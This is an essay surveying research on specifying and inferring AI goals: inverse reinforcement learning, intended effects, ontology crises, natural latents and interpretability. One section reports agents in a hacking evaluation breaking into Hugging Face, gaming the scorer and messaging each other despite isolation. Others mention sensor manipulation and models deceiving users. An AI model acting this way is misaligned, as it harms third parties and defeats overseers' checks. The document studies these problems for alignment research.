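If the assumption is wrong, the observer will be wrong about the reward too. In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how far an agent can depart from the standard models of planning before observers draw false conclusions about its rewards. Arghal and colleagues list such errors among the weaknesses of inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose repotting takes a gardener 2 points of effort today and will save three plants next month. She values each plant at 1 point, but she is impatient and counts anything later than today at half its value. The plants count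 for only 1.5 points, so she puts the job off. An observer who assumes she is patient will conclude that three plants are worth less than 2 points to her, or less than 0.67 each. Watching her put the job off every month for years would only make the observer more confident of this.

Noisy rationality doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes mistakes are random. If someone makes the same mistake every time, the model treats it as a preference. Researchers have built particular biases such as impatience into their models, but they have to know which biases to include.

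People judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. This fits the idea that we understand each other through shared context. We can tell that the woman loved her cactus partly because we might have made the same mistake. It also suggests that our judgements will be less reliable about a machine whose planner came from a very different process.

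The same problem arises with agents that act sensibly, not only with a controller that gets everything backwards. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has an excellent hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have concluded that he probably can't win. Or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win, having judged from his confidence that he holds the unlikely cards. The two motives are exact opposites, but calling is sensible on either. Someone who could read the procedure she follows might be able to tell which motive she has, if they knew what its parts stood for.

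### Intended effects and side effects

Even if an agent is rational, most of its actions have many effects, and it may want only some of them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for which effects an agent intends. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

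In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would suit him just as well, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

The greenhouse controller that follows its camera's count prefers dyeing, which guarantees a count of 10. If doing nothing also guaranteed a count of 10, it would be as good as dyeing, so the controller intends the high count. Dyeing also leaves eight plants ailing. Watering wouldn't become more attractive if it were guaranteed to leave eight plants ailing too, so the controller doesn't intend to harm them. The plants are harmed anyway, so anyone specifying an agent's goals has to consider side effects as well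 as intentions.

The full definition covers actions done for several reasons. Someone may give to charity to help people, impress friends and pay less tax, when none of these reasons would have been enough by itself. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would together make the alternative as good. The definition also counts the necessary steps in a plan as intended. A robot that must stay switched on to fetch coffee intends to stay on, even if it cares only about the coffee.

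This version of the test depends on what the agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which observers guarantee the outcome and watch whether the agent does something else. They apply it to an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put a coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

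They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user said they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. The change suggests the model had intended to get the user to seek help.

In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have drawn the model's attention to what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. It is very hard to guarantee an outcome in a conversation without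 also giving the model new information.

They prove that the behavioural test agrees with the original definition if the agent chooses optimally under every possible change to its surroundings and departs from its default only when it gains from doing so. This again assumes that the agent is rational. The controller that wants sick plants and gets everything backwards would pass the behavioural test for intending healthy ones, because it behaves identically to a controller that does intend them.

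### Is there a fact about what an agent wants?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal. It mainly criticises a measure inspired by Dennett, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. A mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze scores highly for wanting cheese, and one that wanders at random scores low.

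Some of their objections concern cases where all actions are equally good. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse that looks for it does no better than one that wanders. They accept that more careful definitions could deal with such cases. They also argue that the usual models assume a single agent in surroundings that don't respond to it. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.

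Rajcic and Søgaard's most important objection is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or anything that will stop it feeling hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to have it. Each description fits what the mouse has done so far, and we could keep adding more forever. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself. They would rather observe how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the agents want.

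Dennett's answer to this is that although we choose whether to treat something as having goals, we don't choose how well our predictions then turn out. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss researchers who would say that these measures are still useful tools, and they are open to this view if people state their assumptions and use the measures only where they are suitable. Someone specifying a goal also rarely needs the one correct description of it. A greenhouse owner, for example, wants to know whether the controller is pursuing healthy plants or a high camera count. Those two goals lead to different actions once there is dye on the bench, whoever is looking. Seeing what the controller does then may not show whether it cares about plants in general or just these ten, but it will rule out some of the dangerous possibilities.

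Arghal and colleagues take the objections seriously but still try to measure goal-directedness. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate small mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. It also fetched a key when a door required one, and reached the goal every time.

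Arghal and colleagues then removed the door. The model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It may have had a weak preference for keys or a mistaken belief that it needed one. Observers can't tell which from its moves alone, and the researchers conclude that observers should also examine a model's internal activity.

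### Predicting what an agent will do next

Even if we knew an agent's goal, we would still have to know what it believed to predict what it would do somewhere new. Bellot and colleagues work out how much we can learn from its past behaviour. They assume that observers can see how well the agent is doing by its own standard, that it is right about what each action does in familiar conditions, and that it always picks the action it expects to work best.

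They imagine an AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease, A and B:

| Treatment | Patients already seen with the new blood pressure for whom it works | Lowest possible success rate | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% of all patients | 40% | 100% |
| B | 20% of all patients | 20% | 80% |

Doctors now want to use the AI for patients on a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at a level that only 40% of earlier patients had. Treatment A worked for all of that 40% and treatment B for half of them. Nobody has seen what either treatment would do for the other 60% at the new blood pressure, and the AI might believe anything about them. The lowest figures in the table apply if a treatment would fail for all of that 60%, and the highest apply if it would work for all of them.

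Observers can rule out a treatment only if its highest figure is below the other's lowest. Here the ranges overlap, so the AI might choose either. It might believe that A is anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than B to 80 points better. If 90% of earlier patients had had the new blood pressure and the treatments had worked at the same rates, A's range would be 90% to 100% and B's 45% to 55%, so observers could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that no analysis of the same data can narrow these bounds without further assumptions.

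If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice. The bounds also widen if the AI is pursuing something other than the outcome observers can see. Suppose it has its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' test at least 90% of the time when the test says a patient is well. Then, by the AI's standard, A could be anywhere from 64 points worse than B to 82 points better. Without any assumption about how that idea relates to the test, observers can't predict anything.

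These results limit what observers can infer about an agent's beliefs and future choices, and they mostly assume the goal is known. An observer who must also infer the goal has a harder task.

### What motivated the agents that attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during ExploitGym, a test of their hacking ability. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

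The order of events supports this. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also called *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats. At that point, information about the scorer was more useful to them than another set of answers.

The investigators could also read what the agents wrote. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. In a thread preserved by The Code/X Archive, one investigator says the team also got a fairly good overall picture of the agents' written reasoning on some important topics, including whether they knew their actions were unwanted.

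But the same investigator claims only "some understanding of the events", and says that the team relied partly on other AIs for help. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed, so the written record isn't fully reliable. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and a motive attributed to the group may not apply to every agent.

It is also unclear why the agents wanted to understand the scorer. One of the investigators wrote an essay about the incident for Planned Obsolescence, and a commenter suggested that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. Or it may have wanted a high score, whether or not it had done the task. Both motives would lead an agent to study the scorer, but they call for different remedies. An agent trying to do the task may need clearer instructions about what counts as doing it, whereas one that wants the score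 might follow those instructions only when the scorer checks.

Ward and colleagues' test suggests an experiment in which researchers run the same agents in a sealed copy of the evaluation and tell some of them at the start exactly how the scorer works. If those agents left the simulated company alone and the others attacked it, that would be good evidence that the agents had attacked to learn about the scorer. Another version, in which cheating could no longer raise the score, might help show why they wanted this knowledge. Outsiders can't run these experiments without access to the models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data.

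## Can a goal stated in human concepts be expressed in the agent's concepts?

Even if the greenhouse owner could write a goal directly into the controller, she would have to express it in the controller's concepts. She wants healthy plants, but the controller may represent the greenhouse in terms of gas flows, patches of colour or quantities that people have no names for. A utility function can rank only what the agent represents, so somebody has to find out what corresponds to her plants in the controller's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world.

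### How a goal is written and what it means

The same goal can take many forms. Someone who wants to eat out less could instead aim to cook at home more. The two goals are nearly equivalent, but the second is easier to plan for, because it's easier to pick a dish than to think of all the restaurants to avoid. The example comes from *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), which borrows the terms "syntax" and "semantics" from linguistics. The syntax of a goal is how an agent encodes it, and the semantics is what the encoding means. In reinforcement learning, the encoding is a set of rewards. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. On Abel and Ho's account, the rewards together express a preference among policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.

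Changing how a goal is encoded can accidentally change its meaning. If the owner adds a bonus point whenever an ailing plant recovers, the controller can earn points by repeatedly letting a plant wilt and reviving it. She can prevent this by also subtracting a point whenever a healthy plant starts to ail, so that the cycle earns nothing.

Some meanings can't be expressed in a given encoding. Suppose the controller visits an east room and then a west room, leaving the vents in each either open or shut, and the owner is happy only if both are open or both are shut. A reward that depends only on which room the controller is in and what it does there can't express this preference. Opening the west vents would have to earn more than shutting them when the east vents are open, and less when the east vents are shut, but this reward is the same in both cases. A reward that also depended on how the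 controller had left the east room could express the preference. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that rewards based only on the latest situation can't express every division of policies into good and bad ones.

A preference among policies still doesn't refer to anything in the world. In a building with no dye, a reward for healthy plants and a reward for a high camera count favour the same policies, so by this standard they mean the same thing there. But the owner means the plants, whether or not the camera's count could be wrong.

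### The pointers problem

People mostly care about things they never observe directly. For example, we infer that there is a tree from the light that reaches our eyes. Trees, health and other people's happiness are latent variables, which are unobserved parts of a model that explain observations. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks what these variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model, and what it means for them to correspond.

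He imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In some of these worlds a genocide is quietly taking place. He ranks a world low if he notices a mass grave in a news broadcast, but he usually sees no sign of the killing. The AI concludes that he wants genocides kept out of the news.

The AI should evidently care about what is really happening, not about a person's estimate of it. But Wentworth asks what the AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Such a person wants the ghosts to really be happy, rather than just wanting to believe it, but ghosts don't exist.

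This leaves the AI with two bad options. If it uses the person's model of the world, it may predict badly, because the model is wrong. If it uses its own better model, the things the person values may not be in it. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't help much, since they can't foresee what the actions will lead to. Someone who lived before modern science might not even have understood a proposal to edit genes.

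Watching what people do doesn't settle the matter either, even if they are perfectly rational. Their choices depend on their estimates, so the choices don't show what they would want if those estimates were wrong. People may also care about the happiness of others whom their actions will never affect, and none of their choices will reveal this.

Wentworth thinks that some latent variables correspond to something in the world. Trees, for example, are a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different mind could notice that it can learn something about other trees by examining one. He hopes that many of the things people care about are also patterns in the world, unlike ghosts.

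### An agent that makes diamonds

"Plant" and "happiness" are vague concepts, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from vagueness. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, therefore chose a goal that seems physically precise. He asked how to specify an agent with vast computing power that would make as much diamond as possible. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained alignment research, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

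The natural agent to try is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised design. AIXI considers every program that could predict what its sensors will report, and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. The best of these programs presumably represents diamonds somewhere, but we have no general rule for finding where. We know the meaning only of the program's output, such as a prediction of what a webcam will show. An agent told to maximise pictures of diamonds would take over the webcam and show itself pictures, just as the greenhouse controller would hang a photograph in front of its lens.

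We could instead restrict the agent to models in which atoms are the basic objects. A program can then count the carbon atoms with the right bonds in any world the agent imagines. But real atoms have parts, and the agent can't consider a universe made of quantum fields. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining explanation is that it lives in a universe of indivisible atoms, containing a gigantic computer that simulates the quantum physics it observes. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation and stops caring about the diamonds we know. Arbital compares this to caring only about diamonds made of carbon that has no parts.

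A more ordinary change could cause the same problem much earlier. A realistic agent will keep finding more efficient ways to represent diamonds, and each new representation could disconnect its goal from actual diamonds. The agent could ask its programmers what to do, but only if it can still identify them. If its definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, that definition may fail at the same time.

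A commenter on the article thought the problem came largely from the choice of example, because nobody would build a useful AI by writing a definition of diamond into a fixed model of physics. The commenter argued that an AI that learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same method to work out what the word refers to under a new theory, and added that Nick Bostrom had independently given the same response. This is a good objection to definitions written by hand, and language models do learn the meanings of words from data. But an agent can understand diamonds without wanting any, and the commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a problem.

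### What happens when the agent changes its model?

An agent whose goal no longer makes sense in its new model is in what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. He proposes to resolve it by translating each state in the new model back into the old one. The translation, written φ, can be uncertain, so it gives each old state *o* a probability for every new state *s*. The agent then values a new state by averaging:

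U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × U_old(*o*)

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a translation from old states to new ones. He wants each model to be able to simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, uses that model to predict what moving left will do, and translates the answer back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. Both models should also predict the same observations for the agent. His program searches for the pair of translations that comes closest to meeting these conditions.

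He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs of the search was:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
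| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, so the agent still goes to the right end. If its goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the new middle place would have had about half the utility of the original goal, only because the middle is equally far from both ends.

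De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and it would take too much computation for large ones. He also considered avoiding crises by defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, which never goes out of date, but rejected this because the agent might then manipulate its own sensors.

The greenhouse controller can face the same kind of crisis. In its old model, a plant is either healthy, worth 1, or dead, worth 0. Healthy plants look green and grow, while dead ones look brown and never recover. The controller then learns to model plants as collections of cells. A plant whose cells are all alive translates to "healthy", and one whose cells are all dead translates to "dead". But a frost can kill every cell above the soil and leave the roots alive. The plant then looks brown, like a dead one, but grows again in spring, which only a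 healthy plant could do in the old model. De Blanc requires the models to agree about what the agent sees and about what happens next. For this plant, the first requirement favors "dead" and the second favors "healthy".

The choice matters when fuel is short on a cold night. The controller can warm the whole greenhouse a little, so that all ten plants lose their shoots but keep their roots. Or it can keep one corner warm enough that four plants survive unharmed, while the other six die completely.

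| Value of a plant with live roots and dead shoots | Warm everything a little | Keep one corner warm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | One corner |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | Everything |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | Everything |

The controller's decision changes at 0.4. Learning more about cells won't help it determine which side of 0.4 is right, because that depends on what the plants are for. A florist who sells flowers next week has no use for roots, but someone who has kept the same roses for thirty years would happily wait until spring. The owner may never have thought about this, since the word "healthy" covered every case she had met.

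Arbital makes the same point about diamonds. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. People face a harder version when they ask how much to care about chimpanzees, whose minds have some but not all of the parts of a human mind. Arbital recommends that an agent ask about such cases when the answer would affect its plans, instead of averaging over the possible meanings as the value of 0.5 does.

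A discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. If the right translation depends on human values, how could an algorithm learn it from people's answers to purely factual questions? One participant suggested that the information about values would come from assuming that a true boundary exists. In the frosted greenhouse, the florist and the rose grower could agree on every fact about every cell and still need different translations.

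### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the most formal answer so far to the question of when two agents can be sure of translating a concept between their models. It considers two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ that meets two conditions.

The first condition is mediation, which requires Λ to account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other. Once you know Λ, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other:

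P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy, which requires that you can work out Λ from either part alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an example. You can measure it from a small region anywhere in the container, and once you know it, examining the molecules in one region gives you almost no information about those in a distant one.

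In a simple example, a factory has four coin-making machines, all equally likely to have made a given coin. Coins from machines 1 and 2 land heads 70% of the time, and coins from machines 3 and 4 land heads 30% of the time. Alice and Bob see the same coin flipped in two batches of 20. Alice explains the results by whether the coin is biased toward heads or tails, while Bob explains them by which machine made it.

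Alice's variable mediates between the batches. Someone who doesn't know the coin's type and sees 14 heads in the first batch will raise their probability of heads on the next flip from 0.5 to about 0.7, but someone who already knows the type learns nothing from the first batch about the second. Her variable is also very nearly redundant, because a single batch with 14 heads and 6 tails favours a heads-heavy coin by

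(0.7 / 0.3)^(14 − 6) ≈ 879 to 1,

and the other batch will usually point the same way.

Bob's explanation determines Alice's, since machines 1 and 2 make heads-heavy coins and machines 3 and 4 make tails-heavy ones. Wentworth and Lorell prove when such a relationship is guaranteed. They assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, agree on how to divide the world into these two parts, and each use a latent variable that mediates between the parts. Under those assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

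Bob's variable fully explains how the two batches are related, so it must contain anything they have in common. Alice can work out her variable from either batch alone, which is the redundancy condition. Her variable is therefore something the batches have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it. The condition is also necessary, because Bob could use either batch itself as his explanation, and that batch would determine Alice's variable only if it were enough to work hers out.

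The guarantee doesn't cover everything Alice might care about. If she treasures coins from machine 1 because her grandfather built it, and Bob thinks only in terms of heads-heavy and tails-heavy, nothing in his model picks out the coins from that machine. This difference could last indefinitely, even if they watch the same flips and predict them equally well.

Real cases are approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. In their worked example, Carol has a coin that could have any bias from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch is almost always enough to tell which side came up more often in the first. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins within about 0.03 of fair. The theorem then implies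 that if the coin's bias is known, the average uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch is at most about twice this, or 0.12 bits.

A small average error can matter a great deal to someone setting a goal. In ordinary plants, either the leaves or the roots are enough to tell whether the plant is alive, so "alive" is roughly redundant across leaves and roots. In a frosted plant, the leaves and roots indicate different answers. Such plants add little to the average error while they are rare, but a controller that counts them as healthy may fill a greenhouse with them.

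The theorem also only shows that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. For a neural network, this would mean examining its internals.

### How much have natural latents achieved?

Wentworth's annual research update, *The Plan* (2025), places this work in a larger strategy. His group hopes to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts, choose a good one as a target, and redirect the AI's search towards it. He calls natural latents a major foothold, and says one could reasonably call them the only rigorous one. The group has shown that information that travels far through a physical system must be approximately conserved and show up in many places. It has also used the conditions, to some extent, to divide a system into natural parts, such as an electronic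 circuit into wires and transistors.

But by 2025 natural latents were no longer the group's main focus. They indicate what information a summary of a system should contain, but give much less guidance on its form. For example, they might identify the variables in the gas laws but not the laws themselves. They also don't show how to fill in realistic fine detail from the summary alone. Wentworth thinks these problems need a new idea, which the group doesn't have yet. Besides studying physical systems, the group now wants to find general rules for how patterns in the world end up inside trained networks, and then use the networks to learn which abstractions are natural.

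One commenter on the update doubted that natural latents were much progress, though they hadn't followed the work closely since the summer of 2024. They thought the theory had generalised too quickly from a few examples and failed to distinguish a particular tree from the category of trees. In another exchange, a participant suggested that people describe so many systems with simple diagrams because they can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would need far too many arrows. A mind that could follow all the arrows might have less use for our summaries. It would still use temperature, because collisions between molecules quickly amplify any uncertainty about their motion, leaving even a superintelligence with only a few quantities to work with, such as energy and volume. It isn't clear how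 many human concepts would remain useful to such a mind for similar reasons.

Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that different minds share many concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out what a word might refer to before they hear it. Neural networks contain many features that people can interpret. Researchers can often merge two networks into one that works, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that modern networks largely converge on common representations. These findings make it likely that a language model has something close to our concept of a tree. They are weaker evidence about minds in general, because merged networks usually started as copies of the same network, and most networks learn from pictures and text that people made.

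### Is "good" a shared concept?

If an AI could find the concept of good the way it finds the concept of a tree, the person specifying its goal might only have to point to that concept. In a 2026 exchange called *Dialogue*, the AI safety researcher known as davidad argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models went from merely mirroring human values to learning a natural abstraction of what it means to be good. He thinks this happened because the most efficient way to become capable involves learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and making them more coherent. He concludes that alignment is much easier than he used to believe.

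Davidad's opponent replies that neither people nor language models have discovered any such abstraction. Human morals work fairly well close to everyday experience but fail badly outside it. Language models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on how someone asks, and they lie to their users. Davidad accepts that models in 2026 often try to deceive people, and blames this partly on training for coding tasks, which rewards cheating, and partly on hostile instructions. A calculus student who understands differentiation can still make mistakes in an exam, but they look different from the mistakes of a student who doesn't.

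The two also disagree about what counts as evidence. Davidad regained his confidence largely by talking to language models, which he admits his earlier self would have found very suspicious. His opponent thinks people who spend hundreds of hours with a system gradually come to judge by its standards, however clever they are. This opponent would give more weight to putting models in many realistic moral situations and classifying how well they acted.

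Asked what would change his mind, he compares morality to integration. Mathematicians have an agreed definition of an integral, known solutions to whole classes of problems, and techniques that work. If "good" were a natural abstraction, he would expect the same kind of progress in morality, such as reliable ways to solve coordination problems, or answers to disputes about abortion and prisons that became common knowledge. Davidad points out that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. He predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032. Earlier in the conversation, the two had failed to agree on whether ending a pregnancy in the first few weeks carries almost no moral weight.

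His opponent's most useful point is that a language model can learn what people think is good more easily than what is good. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, "what people approve of" may well be close to a natural latent across human writing. You could learn a lot about it from one half of a library, and it would help explain what the two halves have in common. Learning it would therefore help a model predict text. But people can approve of things out of ignorance, so an agent that pursued their approval wouldn't necessarily have good intentions.

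A commenter on Wentworth's update gives another reason for doubt. Some concepts, such as love and humour, may depend on how human minds are built. The way our values develop as we learn and reflect may also depend on how our minds are built, so an AI with a different design could know exactly what we value today and still develop those values in a direction we would never have taken. This matters less for a system that only has to follow familiar rules in familiar situations.

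### What ants would ask for

Even a perfect translation might not be enough if the AI understood far more than we do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow set humans' goals. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by people who serve the ants.

In the first memoir, people do exactly what the ants would ask for. They build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. Then a disease arrives and the colonies collapse, because no ant could have asked for a theory of infection. In the second memoir, people are free to act on their own ideas and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them.

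In the next three memoirs, people face different restrictions, and each time the colonies die of a fungus that people understand. In one, people may study the fungus but not act on their theories. In another, they may tell the ants about it but not intervene. In the third, they may take only actions that an ant would recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal. In the sixth memoir, they may do anything that leaves the ants' own surroundings unchanged, and they fill other planets with laboratories to protect one species on Earth. In the last, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some of them would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature.

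In the coin factory example, Bob can express Alice's "heads-heavy" in his own terms, but she can't express "machine 1" in hers. Translating her goal into his concepts therefore doesn't help him choose between coins from machines 1 and 2. Her goal ranks them equally, even if the difference would matter enormously to her once she understood it. A superintelligence might face a great many choices like this.

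People aren't quite in the ants' position, because we can follow explanations and learn new concepts. Conitzer considers whether, with enough help, we could understand anything important that an AI does. He isn't confident that we could, and notes that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum theory a century after physicists developed it. He also allows that his argument may not apply to milder kinds of AI, such as a system that is dangerous only because it is very fast or very good at engineering. The greenhouse owner can judge every plan such a controller is likely to propose, if someone explains it to her. Some of the memoirs may also describe outcomes that people would settle for, although those outcomes would leave out most of what the AI could have done.

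For a superintelligence, Conitzer thinks a lot depends on moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If moral realism is true, a superintelligence could discover those facts, much as davidad hopes, and might need less guidance from our concepts. It would still have to be inclined to act on them, and people would have to accept the result. Conitzer asks whether we would go along if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

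## Can an agent's goals be found by examining its internals or asking it?

Translating a goal into an agent's concepts, or checking which goal it already has, requires looking inside the agent or asking it. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can record every number it computes, which nobody can do with a brain. But it is hard to tell which of those numbers, if any, make up the network's goal.

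The greenhouse controller that chooses actions by its camera's count also predicts how many plants each action will leave healthy. A researcher who searched its internals for "healthy plants" would therefore find a representation of them, even though keeping plants healthy isn't its goal. Many beliefs represent outcomes, as goals must, so finding such a representation doesn't show that the system has that goal.

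The researcher could also try changing what they find. If they lower the count that the controller expects from dyeing the leaves from 10 to 2, it will water the plants instead, because it still expects a count of 9 from watering. Its goal may seem to have changed, but the researcher has only given it a false belief about dye. The controller still seeks the highest count, so if it is offered a photograph of ten green plants, it will hang the photograph in front of the lens.

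To identify an agent's goal from its internals, researchers therefore have to show that some internal feature represents an outcome, that changing the feature changes what the agent pursues, and that the change carries over to situations they didn't use to find the feature. A feature that met all three conditions would be close to the compact, comprehensive determiner that Benson-Tilsen was looking for.

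### Probes, steering and feature dictionaries

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a text is in French. If the probe predicts accurately, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Steering tests whether it does. Researchers pick a direction in the activations, often by subtracting the average on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. They then add this direction while the model is running:

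new activations = *h* + α × *v*

Here *h* is the original activations, *v* is the direction and α sets the strength. If adding an "honesty" direction makes the model more candid, the direction affects candour, but it may also affect other things.

Both methods usually require researchers to decide in advance what to look for, but a feature dictionary doesn't. To build one, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large collection. Someone then has to work out what each feature means, typically by looking at the texts that activate it most.

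### Retargeting the search

Wentworth describes the hopeful case in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes that a trained AI contains a general-purpose search, which can look for ways to reach any target it is given, and that people can express the target they want, such as what the user intends, in the AI's natural concepts. Developers would find the search and the relevant concept inside the AI, then make that concept the search's target.

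Setting the search's target directly would remove the inner alignment problem, because developers wouldn't have to hope that training produced the target they wanted. They would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expects developers would have to repeat the procedure during training, while the search was only partly formed, so that the system didn't become dangerous before they got to it.

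The greenhouse controller has the structure he needs, but one commenter doubted that trained networks will have it. If a system compares ten plans and picks the best, most of the work of planning is coming up with those ten. If the controller's habits lead it to consider only dyes, photographs and coloured lenses, telling it to choose the plan that leaves the most healthy plants won't get the plants watered.

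Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with very specialised methods for judging who is likely to win. Someone could set its search to keep as many pawns as possible, but then neither those methods nor its tables of solved endgames would still help.

Wentworth replied that some shortcuts work for many goals. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls, is a rough guide to which way to go, wherever the start and exit are. People also seem to have a search process that can be given new targets. For example, over a couple of years, one man's job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and making April Fools' jokes. Wentworth concedes that most people run on habit most of the time, and that if someone fixed a person's search on a single target, that person would be very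 unlike a normal human.

A search also produces smaller problems, such as finding a hose to water the plants. Developers would want to replace only the top-level target and let the system choose its own steps. The commenter who raised the ten plans accepted that a trained system could have this structure, but still expected search to play a smaller part.

Even if a model has an internal representation of its goals, that representation may be hard to find. Researchers can locate a model's concept of a tree by showing it trees and seeing which parts of the network respond, but they can't show it an input that displays its own intention.

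### What a maze-solving model represents

Arghal and colleagues looked for goals inside GPT-OSS-20B while it navigated the mazes described earlier. They recorded its activations just before and just after it wrote out its reasoning, and trained probes to predict whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

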